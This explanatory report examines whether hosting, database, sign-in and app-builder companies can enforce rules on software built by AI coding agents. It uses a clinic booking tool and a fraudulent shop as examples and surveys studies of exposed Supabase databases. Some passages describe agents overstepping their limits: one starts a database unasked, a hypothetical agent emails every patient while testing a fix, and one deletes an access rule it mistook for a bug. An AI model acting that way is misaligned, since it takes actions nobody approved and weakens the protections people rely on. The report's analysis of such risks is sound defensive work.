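# Hosting and identity platforms as enforcement points for software built by AI agents

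## How software written by AI agents reaches its users

Hosting platforms run other people's applications or databases on their own machines. Identity platforms establish who a person or program is and issue the credentials that let it reach data and other services. For most of their history, both sold mainly to programmers, but a growing share of the work now comes from AI agents. These are systems built on large language models that take an instruction in plain English, plan the steps, write the code, run it and fix what breaks. Agent-built software is software whose code was mostly written by an agent, which often puts it online as well. Some of it goes into use without any programmer having read the code.

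An application written by an AI agent still needs a machine to run on, a place to keep its data and a way to sign people in. Relatively few companies supply these services to a very large number of applications. This has led to a proposal to treat those companies as enforcement points, which are places software must pass through and where someone can apply a rule and stop violations. The advantage is that one company can correct a setting for a million applications at once. Critics reply that harmful software can move elsewhere, and that a company able to stop bad applications can also stop good ones or take all of them offline by mistake.

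Much depends on what these suppliers actually handle, which is easiest to follow in a single invented case.

### From a request to a running application

Suppose the manager of a small physiotherapy clinic wants to stop taking bookings by phone. She opens an app builder such as Lovable or Replit, a service that turns written requests into an application and usually hosts it too. She types that patients should be able to book, move and cancel appointments online and get an email reminder the day before. These services can also take on far larger jobs. With Missions, which Replit (2026) launched in November, the user states a goal and a budget, and a group of agents plans, builds and tests the software. In Replit's own trial, the agents took two days to build a system for monitoring applications, within a budget of $3,000.

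The app builder passes her request to a language model, often another company's, through an API (application programming interface), a fixed set of requests that one program can send to another. The model returns code. The app builder now has her words, her account details and everything the agent wrote, and it can refuse the job or close the account. The model's supplier sees the text that passes through and can cut off access to the model.

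The code goes into a repository, a store that keeps every saved version. GitHub is the best-known repository host, though an app builder may store the code itself instead of using a separate host. A repository host can scan the code and lock the repository, but it can't reach copies other people have already made.

Next comes the build, which turns the code into files that a server can run and pulls in third-party libraries. Deployment then puts a particular version on machines where people can reach it. Any change to the booking tool, even to the colour of a button, can require another deployment. *Agentic Infrastructure*, by the hosting company Vercel, describes an agent that writes code, gets a temporary preview address, checks the result there and releases it to the public, "all without human intervention". The hosting platform can refuse a deployment. Once the application is running,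 the platform can also monitor its visits, errors and connections to other services, and can take it offline.

The appointments are stored in a database, along with names, phone numbers and perhaps the reason for each visit. Supabase and Neon both supply databases of this kind. Database permissions are rules about who may read or change which data. The finest-grained kind, row-level security, sets these rules for individual records. The sample code on Supabase's *The Postgres Development Platform* shows a to-do list that connects with an address and an "anon" key and requests every item in a table. The key isn't secret, because it is sent to the browser of anyone who opens the page. In the clinic's app, row-level security is what would limit such a request to the patient's own records. If the agent omits the rules or writes them too loosely, a patient could read the clinic's entire appointment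 book.

Patients need a web address to find the tool. According to the price list in ChangeRadar's *Lovable*, a snapshot from November 2026, the free plan includes five addresses ending in lovable.app, and paid plans let customers use their own domain. With a lovable.app address, the app builder controls the name as well. If the manager buys her own domain, she does so through a registrar such as GoDaddy, which knows the name and who paid for it but nothing about the appointments. Suspending the name makes the tool hard to find, but the software keeps running.

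Patients then sign in with a credential, which is anything that proves identity to a system, such as a password or a secret key. After checking a patient's identity, the system issues a token, another credential that is usually valid for a limited time and a limited set of actions. The patient's browser sends the token with each request so the patient doesn't have to retype the password. Google and Okta run identity platforms, and Supabase bundles sign-in with its database. Whoever runs the sign-in knows who logged in and when, and can lock out one patient or all of them.

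To send reminders, the booking tool needs access to the clinic's email. Lovable's *We just raised $400M in Series C funding* (2026) mentions connections to Google Workspace and Microsoft 365 among the company's recent features. The manager clicks "allow", and the email provider issues a token to the booking tool. A token that can only send messages is a much smaller risk than one that can also read ten years of correspondence with patients. The provider can revoke the token at any time, which would stop the reminders but not the bookings.

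| Step | Kind of company, with examples | What it can see | What it can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request and code | App builder (Lovable, Replit) | The request, the code, the customer's account | The account and the agent's work |
| Repository | Code host (GitHub) | Every saved version of the code | The repository, but no copies held elsewhere |
| Build and deployment | Hosting platform (Vercel, Netlify) | The code, its libraries and settings | The release of a new version |
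| Hosting | Hosting platform (Vercel, Cloudflare) | Visits, errors, outgoing connections | The running application |
| Database | Database host (Supabase, Neon) | Tables, permissions and, in principle, the records | All access to the data |
| Web address | Registrar (GoDaddy) or app builder | The name and who pays for it | The address only |
| Sign-in | Identity platform (Okta, Google) | Who signs in, and when | One user's access, or everyone's |
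| Email | Email provider (Google, Microsoft) | What the tool does in the mailbox | The tool's token |

The clinic manager may deal with only one or two of these companies. Sacra's investor profile *Supabase* explains that Lovable Cloud, Lovable's built-in back end, bundles Supabase's databases, sign-in and file storage. Someone who makes an app this way never opens a Supabase account, and Supabase bills Lovable. So Supabase may hold the patients' records but have no direct relationship with the clinic, which is Lovable's customer. Enforcing a rule such as "check who is behind each medical application" would require the two companies to cooperate.

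A general cloud provider, such as Amazon Web Services, is even further removed from the original request. It rents out computers, storage and networks, and the customer (or the customer's agent) decides what to install on them. An app builder has the manager's request for a booking tool, while the cloud provider underneath has an account, a bill and a pattern of use, from which it would be hard to tell what the software is for. Companies like Vercel and Supabase fall somewhere between, but the divisions are shifting. Sacra reports that Supabase has begun testing a service that runs applications beside their databases, while Vercel has added back ends and agreed to buy a maker of sign-in software. If that continues, a single company will see more of the software's route to its users than it does now.

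### Careless, malicious and unauthorised software

Three different things could go wrong around the clinic's tool, and a control that works well against one may do nothing about the others.

Careless software does what its maker wanted but also exposes data that the maker never meant to share, as the appointment book without row-level security does. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* describes a real case, in which Red Access, an Israeli security firm, found a hospital's app open to the public, including summaries of conversations between doctors and patients. Makers of careless software are usually glad when somebody stops them, but the mistake is hard to recognise because many applications are public on purpose. Base44, another app builder, told Axios that the owners of two supposedly exposed applications had deliberately made them public.

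Malicious software is harmful by design. A stranger could ask the same app builder for a page that looks just like the clinic's and collects patients' card numbers. This is phishing. Red Access found phishing sites built with Lovable that imitated brands including Bank of America and FedEx, and Lovable said it had begun to review and remove them. Warning the maker of such a page achieves nothing, because they already know what is wrong with it and will try to get round whatever blocks it.

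Unauthorised software takes an action that nobody approved. Fritchey (2026), in *What happens when your AI coding agent starts a database*, describes a mild first-hand case, in which a coding agent started a database on its own while he was building an app with it. A worse case could occur at the clinic if an agent sent to fix a faulty reminder tested its repair by emailing every patient on file. Because the manager is honest and the tool's token is genuine, the messages would look to the email provider like ones she had allowed. Limiting the token to a few dozen messages a day might help, but checking her identity more thoroughly would not.

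### Why nobody reads the code

Software teams have long relied on a second programmer to read each change before it goes live. On GitHub, a programmer submits the change as a pull request, a proposal that a colleague can question, correct or reject. Reviewers miss some problems, but they do question obvious mistakes, such as a database table of patient records with no access rules.

The clinic has no programmers. According to Lovable's *A first look at the build economy* (2026), 80% of the people building on the platform describe their roles as non-technical. Lovable aims its product at such people, so the figure is weak evidence about software in general, but it does describe the customers of one of the largest app builders. Even in firms that employ engineers, the builder may work in another department. Knight (2026), in *Supabase rebuilds its backend for agent-native governance*, reports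 that staff in sales and human resources now release applications that once needed experienced engineers. The clinic's manager could ask to see her tool's code, but she couldn't judge the several thousand lines she would get, and she would find it more persuasive to see the tool working.

The other reason is speed. An agent loses much of its advantage if it has to wait for a human reviewer, and the platforms are deliberately removing such waits. Harold Giménez, who runs product and technology at Supabase, told Knight's interviewers that the company wants agents to do their job without human intervention. He also raised the problem of how to secure everything "if there's no human looking at this".

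Cloudflare's *Enterprise AI Vibe Coding Platform* is a design for companies that want their own app builder ("vibe coding" means making software by describing it in ordinary language). It assumes that AI-written code is untrusted and puts the protection in the platform. For instance, the application never handles real passwords or keys, because the platform adds them to outgoing requests. The design includes human review only "where required".

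Many agents work inside ordinary engineering teams, where their changes still go through the same review queue as everyone else's. Amplifying (2026), a research group that tracks coding agents, sampled the 1,990 most recent public pull requests on GitHub on December 1 and found visible signs of an agent in 17.8% of them. That is probably an undercount, because an agent's work doesn't have to be labeled. A pull request also shows only that someone could have read the change, not whether anyone read it carefully.

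### How much agent-built software there is

The available figures come mostly from companies that benefit from large ones, and they count different things.

Supabase has the clearest absolute number. In *Supabase is acquiring Turso*, the company's chief executive, Copplestone (2026), put the total at over one million new databases a week in October, including those created by people. In December Knight put the agents' share at about 60%, which would mean more than 600,000 a week. Sacra puts the share nearer 70%. The two sources may define the share differently, since it isn't obvious whether an agent or a person "created" the database that appeared when the clinic manager pressed a button in Lovable.

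Databricks' *State of AI Agents* (2026) reports that AI agents built 80% of databases on Neon as of October 2025, up from 0.1% two years earlier. Databricks owns Neon, a database service that is popular with agents. The report's summary gives the 80% figure for databases in general, but the chart behind it covers only Neon. Agents also created 97% of Neon's branches, which are temporary copies of a database for testing.

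As of September 2026, agents initiated more than half of deployments on Vercel. In a June announcement, Vercel said the share had been under 3% six months earlier. Counting deployments measures activity better than it measures the number of applications, because an agent that releases forty versions of one page in an afternoon adds forty to the count.

App builders report how many projects their users create, but a project may be a business with thousands of customers or an idea dropped after two prompts. Lovable's users had created more than 60 million projects by August 2026, and in June they were adding about a million a week, according to AI Directory, which cited what the company told TechCrunch. Visits are more informative. Lovable reports over 900 million a month to the apps built on it, an average of about 15 per project, though a small minority of projects surely receives most of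 them. *Inside Replit's New Sandbox Engine, Part 1* (Abdulhussein, 2026) mentions "hundreds of millions of projects" on Replit, but that total includes code people wrote themselves, since Replit was in use long before it had an agent.

These numbers can't be added together, because the same application can appear in several of them. The clinic's booking tool might be one project at Lovable, one database at Supabase and a dozen deployments. Much of what the companies count is also short-lived. Neon's *The invisible database running Postgres at runtime* explains that agents often set up a database for a single session or line of experiment. Databricks' *How agentic software development will change databases* reports that the database behind about half of agent-built applications ran for less than ten seconds in total. Arkolith's *Supabase Says AI Tools Push It Past 1M Databases a Week* sensibly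 suggests that companies publish how many databases are still active after 7 or 30 days. That would come closer to the number that matters here, which is how many applications hold real people's information. That number is certainly far smaller than the headline totals, and nobody seems to have measured it.

Even a much lower total would be too large for human reviewers to check. Any control would have to be cheap enough to run on a million databases a week, most of them disposable, and still catch the few that hold patient records. It would also have to work at more than one kind of company. An earlier version of Vercel's *Agentic Infrastructure*, from when agents accounted for 30% of the company's deployments, attributed 75% of those agent deployments to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 6% to the app builders Lovable and v0 combined. Lovable hosts most of its customers' work elsewhere,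 so the Vercel figure understates its role. Still, a rule that only app builders applied would have missed most of what agents were releasing on Vercel.

Every company on the clinic manager's route can already cut off customers, and does so when they don't pay or break the terms of service. Could anyone make these companies use that power, and their less visible controls, to keep agent-built software from doing harm?

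## When a company in the middle can enforce rules

A company may be able to cut off a customer without being able to enforce a rule. The electricity company that supplies a data centre could stop every application inside it, including the clinic's booking tool, but it can't tell which of them leave patient records open to strangers. Cutting the power would shut down the secure applications along with the insecure ones.

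A platform must meet three conditions to be an enforcement point. The software, or each request it makes, must pass through the platform. Its staff or systems must be able to tell whether the software breaks the rule. And the platform's operator must be able to stop the violation, either by blocking it in advance or by stepping in before most of the harm has happened.

Whether a company in the middle can enforce a rule depends on the rule. A registrar can enforce a ban on web addresses that imitate a bank's, because it handles every address it sells and can read them, but it can't enforce a ban on patient records without access rules, because it never handles the records. So it makes more sense to ask whether GoDaddy or Supabase can enforce a particular rule than whether either is an enforcement point in general.

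A chokepoint is hard to avoid, but the company that runs it, such as an electricity company, may have no way to judge what goes through. A regulator writes rules and can fine people who break them, but software doesn't pass through it, so an illegal application runs until somebody notices. An adviser can judge software but can't stop it. If a scanning service emails the clinic manager that her appointment book is public and she doesn't read the email, the book stays public. The same scan would become part of an enforcement point if her host refused to publish the tool until she or the agent fixed the fault.

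### Controls that software can't skip or change

Computer security has a stricter version of this idea, the reference monitor, which goes back to Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the US Air Force. A reference monitor checks every attempt by a program to read or change something. The program must be unable to bypass or tamper with the monitor, and the monitor must be small enough to test completely.

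An application might have a rule that patients may see only their own appointments. An agent could enforce it in the web page by hiding everyone else's bookings, but a patient with a little technical knowledge could skip the page and send a request straight to the database. The agent could instead put the check in the application's server code, which every request does pass through, but the next agent to edit that code might delete it. Row-level security puts the check in the database, outside the application's code. This is much better, though it still fails if the agent holds an administrator's credential and can switch the rule off. The requirement about size is harder to meet, because the database software that applies the rule is huge, even if the rule itself is only a line or two long.

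An agent can tamper with an access rule without any bad intent. If it is told to get rid of an error message, and the error appears because the rule blocks a request, the agent can mistake the rule for a bug. Deleting the rule makes the error go away.

Newer security designs separate deciding whether the rules allow a request from enforcing that decision. NIST, the US standards agency, calls the component that decides the policy decision point and the component that enforces the decision the policy enforcement point. Different companies can do these two jobs. If a bank asks a host to remove a page that it says imitates its own, and the host complies without checking, the bank has in effect made the decision, and if the bank is wrong, the host has removed a legitimate page.

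NIST uses both terms in *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), its guidance on "zero trust", an approach that assumes an attacker may already be inside an organisation's network and so checks each request wherever it comes from. The guidance compares the alternative to an airport, where passengers go through one security checkpoint and then mix freely at the gates, where everyone is trusted. The checkpoint can't control what happens beyond it, so the trusted area should be as small as possible and the checks should sit close to whatever they protect. A test at deployment has the same weakness as the airport checkpoint. It may catch a booking tool that has no access rules, but it can't stop a tool from emailing every patient after it is deployed. Preventing that requires a check at the point where the emails are sent.

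A hosting platform can't copy the zero-trust design unchanged, because Rose and colleagues wrote it for organisations that set rules for their own staff and partners. They exclude anonymous public services, since an organisation can't impose its internal policies on strangers, but they think parts of the design could work for registered customers. The clinic manager is a registered customer of her app builder, but most of the people who open her booking page are strangers to it.

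### From gatekeepers to a six-part argument

Whether a company ought to do the checking is a separate question, and it long predates app builders. Legal scholars have mostly debated it in cases where the clients of accountants and lawyers commit fraud. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they didn't commit but might have prevented. His gatekeepers are private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it, as an auditor does by declining to sign false accounts.

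*A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) quotes Kraakman's four conditions for holding gatekeepers liable for others' misconduct. First, the misconduct must be serious, and no practicable penalty on the wrongdoers will deter it. Second, gatekeepers must have too little reason to step in on their own. Third, they must be able and willing to prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whoever else they could turn to. Fourth, the law must be able to get gatekeepers to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost. Kraakman also considered the harm to innocent third parties, such as honest clients whose accountant starts treating them as suspects. Zittrain found that the framework suited many internet disputes, where the company carrying the material is often easier to find than the person who did the harm.

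These conditions concern when to compel someone. A host may also act voluntarily, and it deals with far more customers than an auditor, about most of whom it knows very little. Adapted to hosting and identity platforms, the case for using them as enforcement points has six premises:

1. The software passes through the platform.
2. The platform can see what matters to the rule.
3. It can act on what it sees with tolerable error.
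4. It has a motive or a duty to act.
5. Avoiding the platform costs more than complying.
6. The harm of giving the platform this power is smaller than the harm prevented.

If all six conditions hold for a particular rule and kind of software, the platform should enforce that rule. If any condition does not hold, the argument fails for that case, though it may still work for another.

Incomplete coverage, missed detections and easy avoidance compound one another. In an invented example, 60% of phishing pages pass through a group of platforms (coverage). The platforms catch 80% of those, and half of the people they block put the same page up elsewhere (displacement). The platforms have then prevented 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 24%, of the phishing pages, and about three-quarters are still online. None of the assumed numbers is especially pessimistic.

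In an economic model described on the blog The Laboratorium (2023), a platform doesn't know which of the items it hosts are harmful, only how likely each one is to be. It can take an item down, leave it up, or pay to find out for certain. The third option matters a great deal when harmful items are rare. Suppose an app builder's customers create a million projects a week, one in a thousand is fraudulent, and an automatic test is right 99% of the time. The test would catch 990 of the 1,000 fraudulent projects, but it would also flag 9,990 honest ones, about ten for every fraud. The app builder might be able to pay people to review all 10,980 flagged projects, but blocking them automatically would be very hard to defend.

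The model also includes externalities, which are costs that fall on someone other than the person making the decision. A host that removes a phishing page loses a customer, while most of the benefit goes to strangers who would have entered their card numbers. This is one reason to doubt that platforms have enough motive to act. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) gives others from corporate law. Gatekeepers may work harder at escaping liability than at preventing wrongdoing, and their income comes from the clients they are supposed to watch.

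Very large firms may be less dependent on the company in the middle. *The New Gatekeepers*, a law review article, describes how US regulators have required companies such as Facebook and Citibank to police the businesses they deal with. Facebook could replace an auditor that refused to approve its privacy practices, but a business that Facebook cuts off may be ruined. Hosting platforms can be in either position, depending on the customer. Lovable would lose very little if one clinic left, but Supabase, which supplies the databases behind Lovable's built-in back end, would be much more reluctant to upset Lovable.

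A badly designed law can weaken the motive further. Zittrain recounts two American cases about defamatory posts. In 1991 a court ruled that the online service CompuServe wasn't liable, partly because it believed the company couldn't screen what users uploaded. In 1995 another court treated a rival, Prodigy, as a publisher with greater responsibility because it did screen posts. Together, the rulings gave companies a reason not to screen. Congress overrode the Prodigy decision a year later, but a new duty on hosts could easily recreate the problem.

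Critics mostly dispute the last premise. *Shielding the Messengers* (2012), from the digital rights group Center for Democracy & Technology, warns that liability and screening duties make companies less willing to host other people's material. A host could decide that the safest policy is to refuse all medical applications, and the physiotherapy clinic would have to go back to answering its phone. *The New Gatekeepers* is more hopeful about large firms as enforcers, but also warns that a poor design would create "unaccountable authority", because these firms make decisions much as a public agency does, without the public's usual chances to object.

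Tuch points out that gatekeeper liability exists to supplement direct penalties on wrongdoers, and that it is justified only if the two together deter wrongdoing more cheaply than the alternatives. Stopping a fraud that the threat of prosecution would have stopped anyway therefore doesn't count as a benefit of enforcement by a platform. Tuch supports some gatekeeper liability schemes, though he thinks it difficult or even impossible to prove to a sceptical policymaker's satisfaction that any of them meets this standard.

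How much each premise matters depends on the software. Someone who has built an application carelessly has little reason to leave the platform, so it matters little how difficult the platform is to avoid. With malicious software, that difficulty may determine whether enforcement works. With unauthorised actions, such as an agent sending test emails to every patient, the main problem is detecting them.

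### Why the amount of computing says so little

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for using cloud providers to enforce rules. It focuses on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and on the companies that supply the many thousands of chips needed to train and run them. There are few such companies, and each typically serves several AI developers, so a government can reach a whole industry through them. Banks already play a similar role when they check customers' identities and watch for money laundering.

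They propose four roles:

- A securer protects models and data from theft.
- A record keeper stores information about customers and their use of computing, which investigators can consult after an incident.
- A verifier checks who customers are and whether their activity matches what they have declared.
- An enforcer restricts or withdraws service when a customer breaks the rules.

Verification relies mainly on two signals, the type of work and the amount of computation, which providers can largely obtain without reading anyone's code or data. Training a frontier model keeps tens of thousands of specialised chips busy at a fairly steady rate, with distinctive patterns of traffic between them and little contact with the outside internet. A provider can estimate the amount of computation from billing records by multiplying the number of chips, the speed of each one, the time in use and the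 share of their capacity being used. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for a training run. Few customers could reach that unnoticed, since Heim and colleagues calculate that it would take around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for 90 days at 34% of their capacity.

In research settings, classifiers have distinguished between kinds of AI workload with 95% accuracy, but Heim and colleagues caution that a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Customers could also evade detection by disguising their work or splitting it between providers.

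For agent-built software, the signals are close to useless. The heavy computation happens on the model supplier's machines while the language model writes the code. The host receives an ordinary web application that sends out pages and looks up a few records. The clinic's booking tool, a phishing page and a bakery's hand-made website would all appear as small, irregular loads on ordinary processors. The damage also doesn't grow with the computation, since a page that steals card numbers can need less computing power than a harmless photo gallery.

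Heim and colleagues deliberately leave out small customers, which keeps the burden on a few large firms and limits the loss of privacy. Rules for agent-built software would have neither advantage, because its makers are numerous and many are private individuals.

Some of the proposal carries over. Heim and colleagues rate record keeping and closing accounts as highly feasible, and neither depends on how much computing a customer uses. They also note that a cloud provider normally can't inspect its customers' code or data, so it can't pick out one dangerous model and switch off only that. This limit affects an app builder less, because it already has the code and the customer's instructions.

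### One fraudulent shop and five companies

Somebody could use an app builder to open an online shop that takes people's money for cheap running shoes and never sends them. The shop might have its own domain name, run on a rented cloud server, keep its orders with a separate database provider and let buyers sign in with an account they already have. The rule to enforce is that nobody may sell goods they don't intend to send.

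| Company | What might suggest fraud | Why an honest shop could look the same | What the company can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain registrar | A name very close to a famous brand's | Resellers use brand names too | The address, until the owner buys another |
| Cloud host | Almost nothing | It serves the same pages to the same kind of visitor | The whole site |
| App builder | A request for invented reviews or a copied logo | Beginners often imitate a shop they like | The site, the code and the account |
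| Database provider | Hundreds of paid orders and none marked as sent | The owner may track deliveries in a spreadsheet | The order records, and probably all sales |
| Sign-in provider | A rush of buyers who never return | A one-day sale has the same effect | Sign-in, but not purchases by guests |

The registrar could enforce a rule against misleading names, but a shop name like "Bargain Running Shoes" doesn't break it. The shop's owner could also avoid the registrar by using a free address from the app builder.

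The cloud host can take the shop offline within minutes, but it has no reason to unless a buyer or a bank complains. It can then enforce the rule on someone else's evidence, which it would need to check, since a rival shoe shop can complain too. If the shop runs inside the app builder's own cloud account, the host may see only one very large customer, and cutting that customer off would take down thousands of honest sites along with the fraudulent one.

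Of the five companies, the app builder has the best view because it follows the shop from the first request through every later change. Kraakman distinguished between two kinds of gatekeeper: bouncers, who turn people away on simple grounds, and chaperones, who know their clients well enough to watch and influence what they do. Only the app builder comes close to being a chaperone. If a person asks the agent for two hundred fake reviews, the request is strong evidence of fraud. But a more careful fraudster would ask for a normal shop and get one. Its code might be identical to an honest shop's, because the fraud is in failing to send customers the shoes they ordered.

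Evidence of the fraud may exist only in the order records, which the database provider stores. To find it, the provider would have to read those records, and to find fraud in general it would have to read the names, addresses and purchases of customers at many honest shops. Heim and colleagues say cloud providers don't look at customer data without permission unless they must do so to maintain the service or comply with the law. The database provider could satisfy the premise about seeing what matters only by reading this data, which would make the premise about harm much harder to satisfy.

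The sign-in provider is the least able to enforce this rule, because buyers can bypass it by checking out as guests. It could better enforce a rule on email access. If the shop asked buyers for permission to read their email, the provider could refuse to issue the token, and the shop would have no other legitimate way to get it.

The firm that processes the shop's card payments, which is not in the table, may be the first company to learn of the problem. Buyers who never receive their shoes ask their banks for a refund, and those claims reach the payment firm. The claims arrive only after the first buyers have paid.

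To deal with fraud that no single gatekeeper would suspect, Tuch suggests encouraging the gatekeepers in a transaction to share what they know. A week-old domain name or a rush of new buyers means little alone, but together with several hundred unshipped orders they would justify a closer look. However, Tuch has in mind the handful of law firms and banks that work on a large corporate deal. For the shoe shop, five companies would have to match their records on millions of customers, nearly all of them honest.

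A rule is much easier to enforce when it doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. Suppose the shoe shop is genuine, but the agent has left its order table open to the public. The database provider can check whether the table has any access rules and refuse requests from strangers until it has some. To do this, it doesn't need to read the orders or know who owns the shop or whether the shoes exist.

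## Safe defaults and isolation

Database tables that strangers can read are probably the best-measured fault in agent-built software, because anyone with a browser and some time can look for them. Researchers made at least six counts between March 2025 and November 2026. The exposure rates they found range from under 1% to nearly half, mostly because they searched in different places and counted different things.

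Reports on this subject also tend to treat two different mistakes as one. The first is an open application, which anyone can use without signing in, such as a hospital staff rota put online with no sign-in. The second is an open database, which a stranger can query directly even if the application has a working sign-in screen. Hiding the application from the public fixes the first mistake, but it doesn't help a clinic whose booking page has to be public.

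### How often strangers can read the data

In March 2025 a researcher scanned 1,645 applications from Lovable's showcase and found 170, or 10.3%, with databases that strangers could read or write to. The figures come from social media posts collected in Intruder's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), a page on the vulnerability identified through the scan. The exposed data included email addresses, payment details and API keys. The showcase applications aren't a random sample and may be more polished or more ambitious than the rest.

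CVE numbers identify entries in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. This entry covers Lovable up to April 15, 2025, and describes row-level security so weak that an attacker could read or write any database table of the sites Lovable generated. The severity score is 9.3 out of 10, largely because the attack is easy, works remotely and requires no account. Lovable disputes the entry on the grounds that customers are responsible for their own data. Software makers normally fix a vulnerability by releasing a new version for users to install, but this fault was in each customer's own database. Improving Lovable's agent would therefore help future customers but leave the 170 existing databases unchanged.

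Lovable, Replit, Base44 and Netlify put customers' work on domains the platforms own by default. According to PPC Land (2026), which retells an investigation by WIRED, Red Access, the Israeli firm that found the hospital's app, looked for open applications by searching Google and Bing for those domains together with other terms. The firm found about 380,000 publicly accessible assets.

News reports disagree about what the figure of 5,000 counts. Axios describes it as the number of assets containing sensitive corporate data. WIRED reports that more than 5,000 applications had almost no security and that close to 2,000 of those appeared to expose private data. The Hacker News (2026), drawing on the firm's own report, says roughly 5,000 assets looked corporate and more than 2,000 of them contained sensitive data. TechTarget reports 5,000 corporate applications, 40% of them with sensitive data.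 The last three accounts all point to about 2,000 exposures, so Axios may have applied the description of the smaller group to the larger number.

Even the figure of 2,000 is uncertain. Red Access says it contacted the apparent owners of a few dozen applications, who confirmed that they had exposed data. But WIRED couldn't be sure that the records it saw were as real or as sensitive as they looked, and Wix, which owns Base44, objected that anyone can easily fake an application full of user data. The count could also be too low, because the search missed every application that a customer had moved to their own domain.

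Antipov (2026), in *ИИ собрал приложение, но забыл закрыть базу*, describes how the security company UpGuard searched for open databases. It used BuiltWith, a catalogue of the technology behind websites, and Google's Chrome UX Report to collect about 300,000 websites that showed signs of using Supabase. The researchers took each project's address and public key from the site's code and asked the database for a table named "users". If there was no such table, the error message sometimes included the name of an existing one. They could read a table in 16,326 databases, a little over 5% of the number of sites. Abbi Labs, a scanning company that cites the study on its website, *Security monitoring for AI-built apps*, says that 9,104 of the databases held personal data.

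UpGuard judged the contents of most of these databases from the names of tables and fields, without downloading the records, and opened a few to check. One belonged to a service for makers of adult content. Its records on 65,467 users included names, dates of birth and details from identity documents, and it also held more than 100,000 private messages. Another, from a service for people moving to Canada, contained 884 passwords in plain text.

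This method can miss exposed databases and flag harmless ones. If the clinic's tool kept its records in a table named "patients", it could have passed the test even though anyone could access them, while a "users" table containing only public nicknames would have failed. The 300,000 sites also include work by human programmers, although *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles* (Loupia, 2026) reports that UpGuard blames applications designed by coding agents.

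The most recent count, by the Hamburg security firm Crissy Field and the newspaper Handelsblatt, covers only Lovable. Handelsblatt reported the results on November 3. *Lovable-Apps* (Cornelißen, 2026) says the firm searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found 159,041 Lovable projects from between December 2025 and September 2026. Of the 34,545 it examined that stored their data in Supabase, 24,664 sent database records to a visitor who hadn't signed in, and in 7,403 of those the records included email addresses.

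The 24,664 figure is not a count of leaks, because many of these records are meant to be public. A bakery that stores its price list in a database has to send the list to every visitor, and the clinic's tool has to show strangers which appointment times are free. Crissy Field warns that even the 7,403 isn't a confirmed number of leaks, because some of the addresses are public contact details or test data. It also says that its sample doesn't represent all Lovable applications, and it sells security reviews, so it could benefit from alarming results. Still, nobody would have meant to publish some of what it found, such as more than 1,000 records with passport numbers and 280,000 emails that one company had sent to its customers.

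The results of two smaller studies of Supabase sites differ more widely. Symbiotic Security's *We Scanned 1,072 Vibe Coded Apps, 98% Had Security Flaws!* (2026) found fully readable tables on 39 sites (3.6%) and tables that strangers could write to on 14 sites. The 98% in the title counts sites with any detected flaw, and the firm rated more than half of those flaws as low severity or informational. Cornelißen mentions a study in which Christopher Helm checked 670 German websites in May 2026 and found almost half of the Supabase databases open.

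These findings do not give a reliable rate of exposure for agent-built software as a whole. But thousands of databases were open, nearly always because of the same fault, and many held data that should have been private.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, shows how much can depend on a safe default. SecurityBrief UK reports that researchers at the security firm Wiz found a Supabase key in the site's public code. The key let them read and write to the database because Moltbook hadn't turned on protection in the database itself. The exposed data included about 30,000 users' email addresses, thousands of private conversations between agents and around 1.5 million API keys. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* found 88 registered agents for every human owner, so the number of keys is much larger than the number of people affected. With write access, a stranger could have altered the site's content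 as well as copied it.

*Aikido*, Supabase's listing for a partner's scanning tool, explains that a public key is safe only if somebody has set the access rules correctly. Having such a key in Moltbook's code was not in itself the mistake.

### What Supabase changed in 2026

Supabase builds a web interface, the Data API, from the tables in each project, so a web page can read and write records with no server code in between. The API covers tables in the "public schema". Despite its name, this is only the default location for new tables in Postgres, the underlying database software.

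Every request to the Data API has one of three roles: `anon` for visitors who haven't signed in, `authenticated` for signed-in users, and `service_role` for the application's own trusted server code. A grant is a permission for one role to read (`select`), add (`insert`), change (`update`) or remove (`delete`) rows in one table. Grants and row-level security are separate layers. In the clinic, a grant determines whether patients can use the appointments table at all, and row-level security determines which appointments each patient sees.

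Supabase (2026) explains that its old default settings gave all three roles all four permissions on every new table in the public schema. A stranger could therefore reach a table as soon as it was created and, if row-level security was off, could read, change or delete every row.

Antipov notes that Supabase already enables row-level security by default for tables created through its web dashboard. But agents usually create tables by running commands instead, and those tables could lack the protection.

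When Supabase started, a person reviewed each change to a database's structure and turned on row-level security along the way. The company says it changed the default because much of this work now falls to agents, scripts and app builders, often with nobody checking the changes. Agents create most of Supabase's new databases, so the assumption that a person will review each change no longer fits most of its business.

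Since the change, a new table has no grants for the Data API until someone writes them. From April 28, 2026, Supabase customers could choose this behaviour when creating a project. On May 30 it began to become the default for new projects, over a few weeks, and Supabase set October 30 as the date for applying it to all existing projects. Supabase planned several rounds of emails to the owners of active projects, and its Security Advisor, a tool that lists risky settings, flagged the affected tables.

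For the clinic's appointments table, adapted from Supabase's own example, the agent would now have to write something like this:

```sql
-- 1. Let signed-in patients and the clinic's server use the table
grant select, insert, update, delete
  on public.appointments to authenticated;
grant select, insert, update, delete
  on public.appointments to service_role;

-- 2. Turn on row-level security
alter table public.appointments enable row level security;

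-- 3. Let each patient read their own appointments
create policy "patients can read their own appointments"
  on public.appointments
  for select
  to authenticated
  using (auth.uid() = patient_id);
```

Step 1 leaves out `anon`, so a visitor who hasn't signed in gets an error. In step 3, the database compares `auth.uid()`, the user ID in the patient's sign-in token, with the `patient_id` in each row. Patients can't book anything yet, because the grant allows them to add rows but no policy does. The agent would need to add policies for booking, moving and cancelling.

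The two layers combine as follows when a stranger tries to read the table:

| Grant to `anon` | Row-level security | What the stranger gets |
|---|---|---|
| None | On or off | An error |
| Read | Off | Every appointment |
| Read | On, with no policy | An empty list |
| Read | On, with a policy that is always true | Every appointment |

If an agent creates a table of appointments without securing it, the result under the new default is an error, whereas under the old default strangers could read every appointment.

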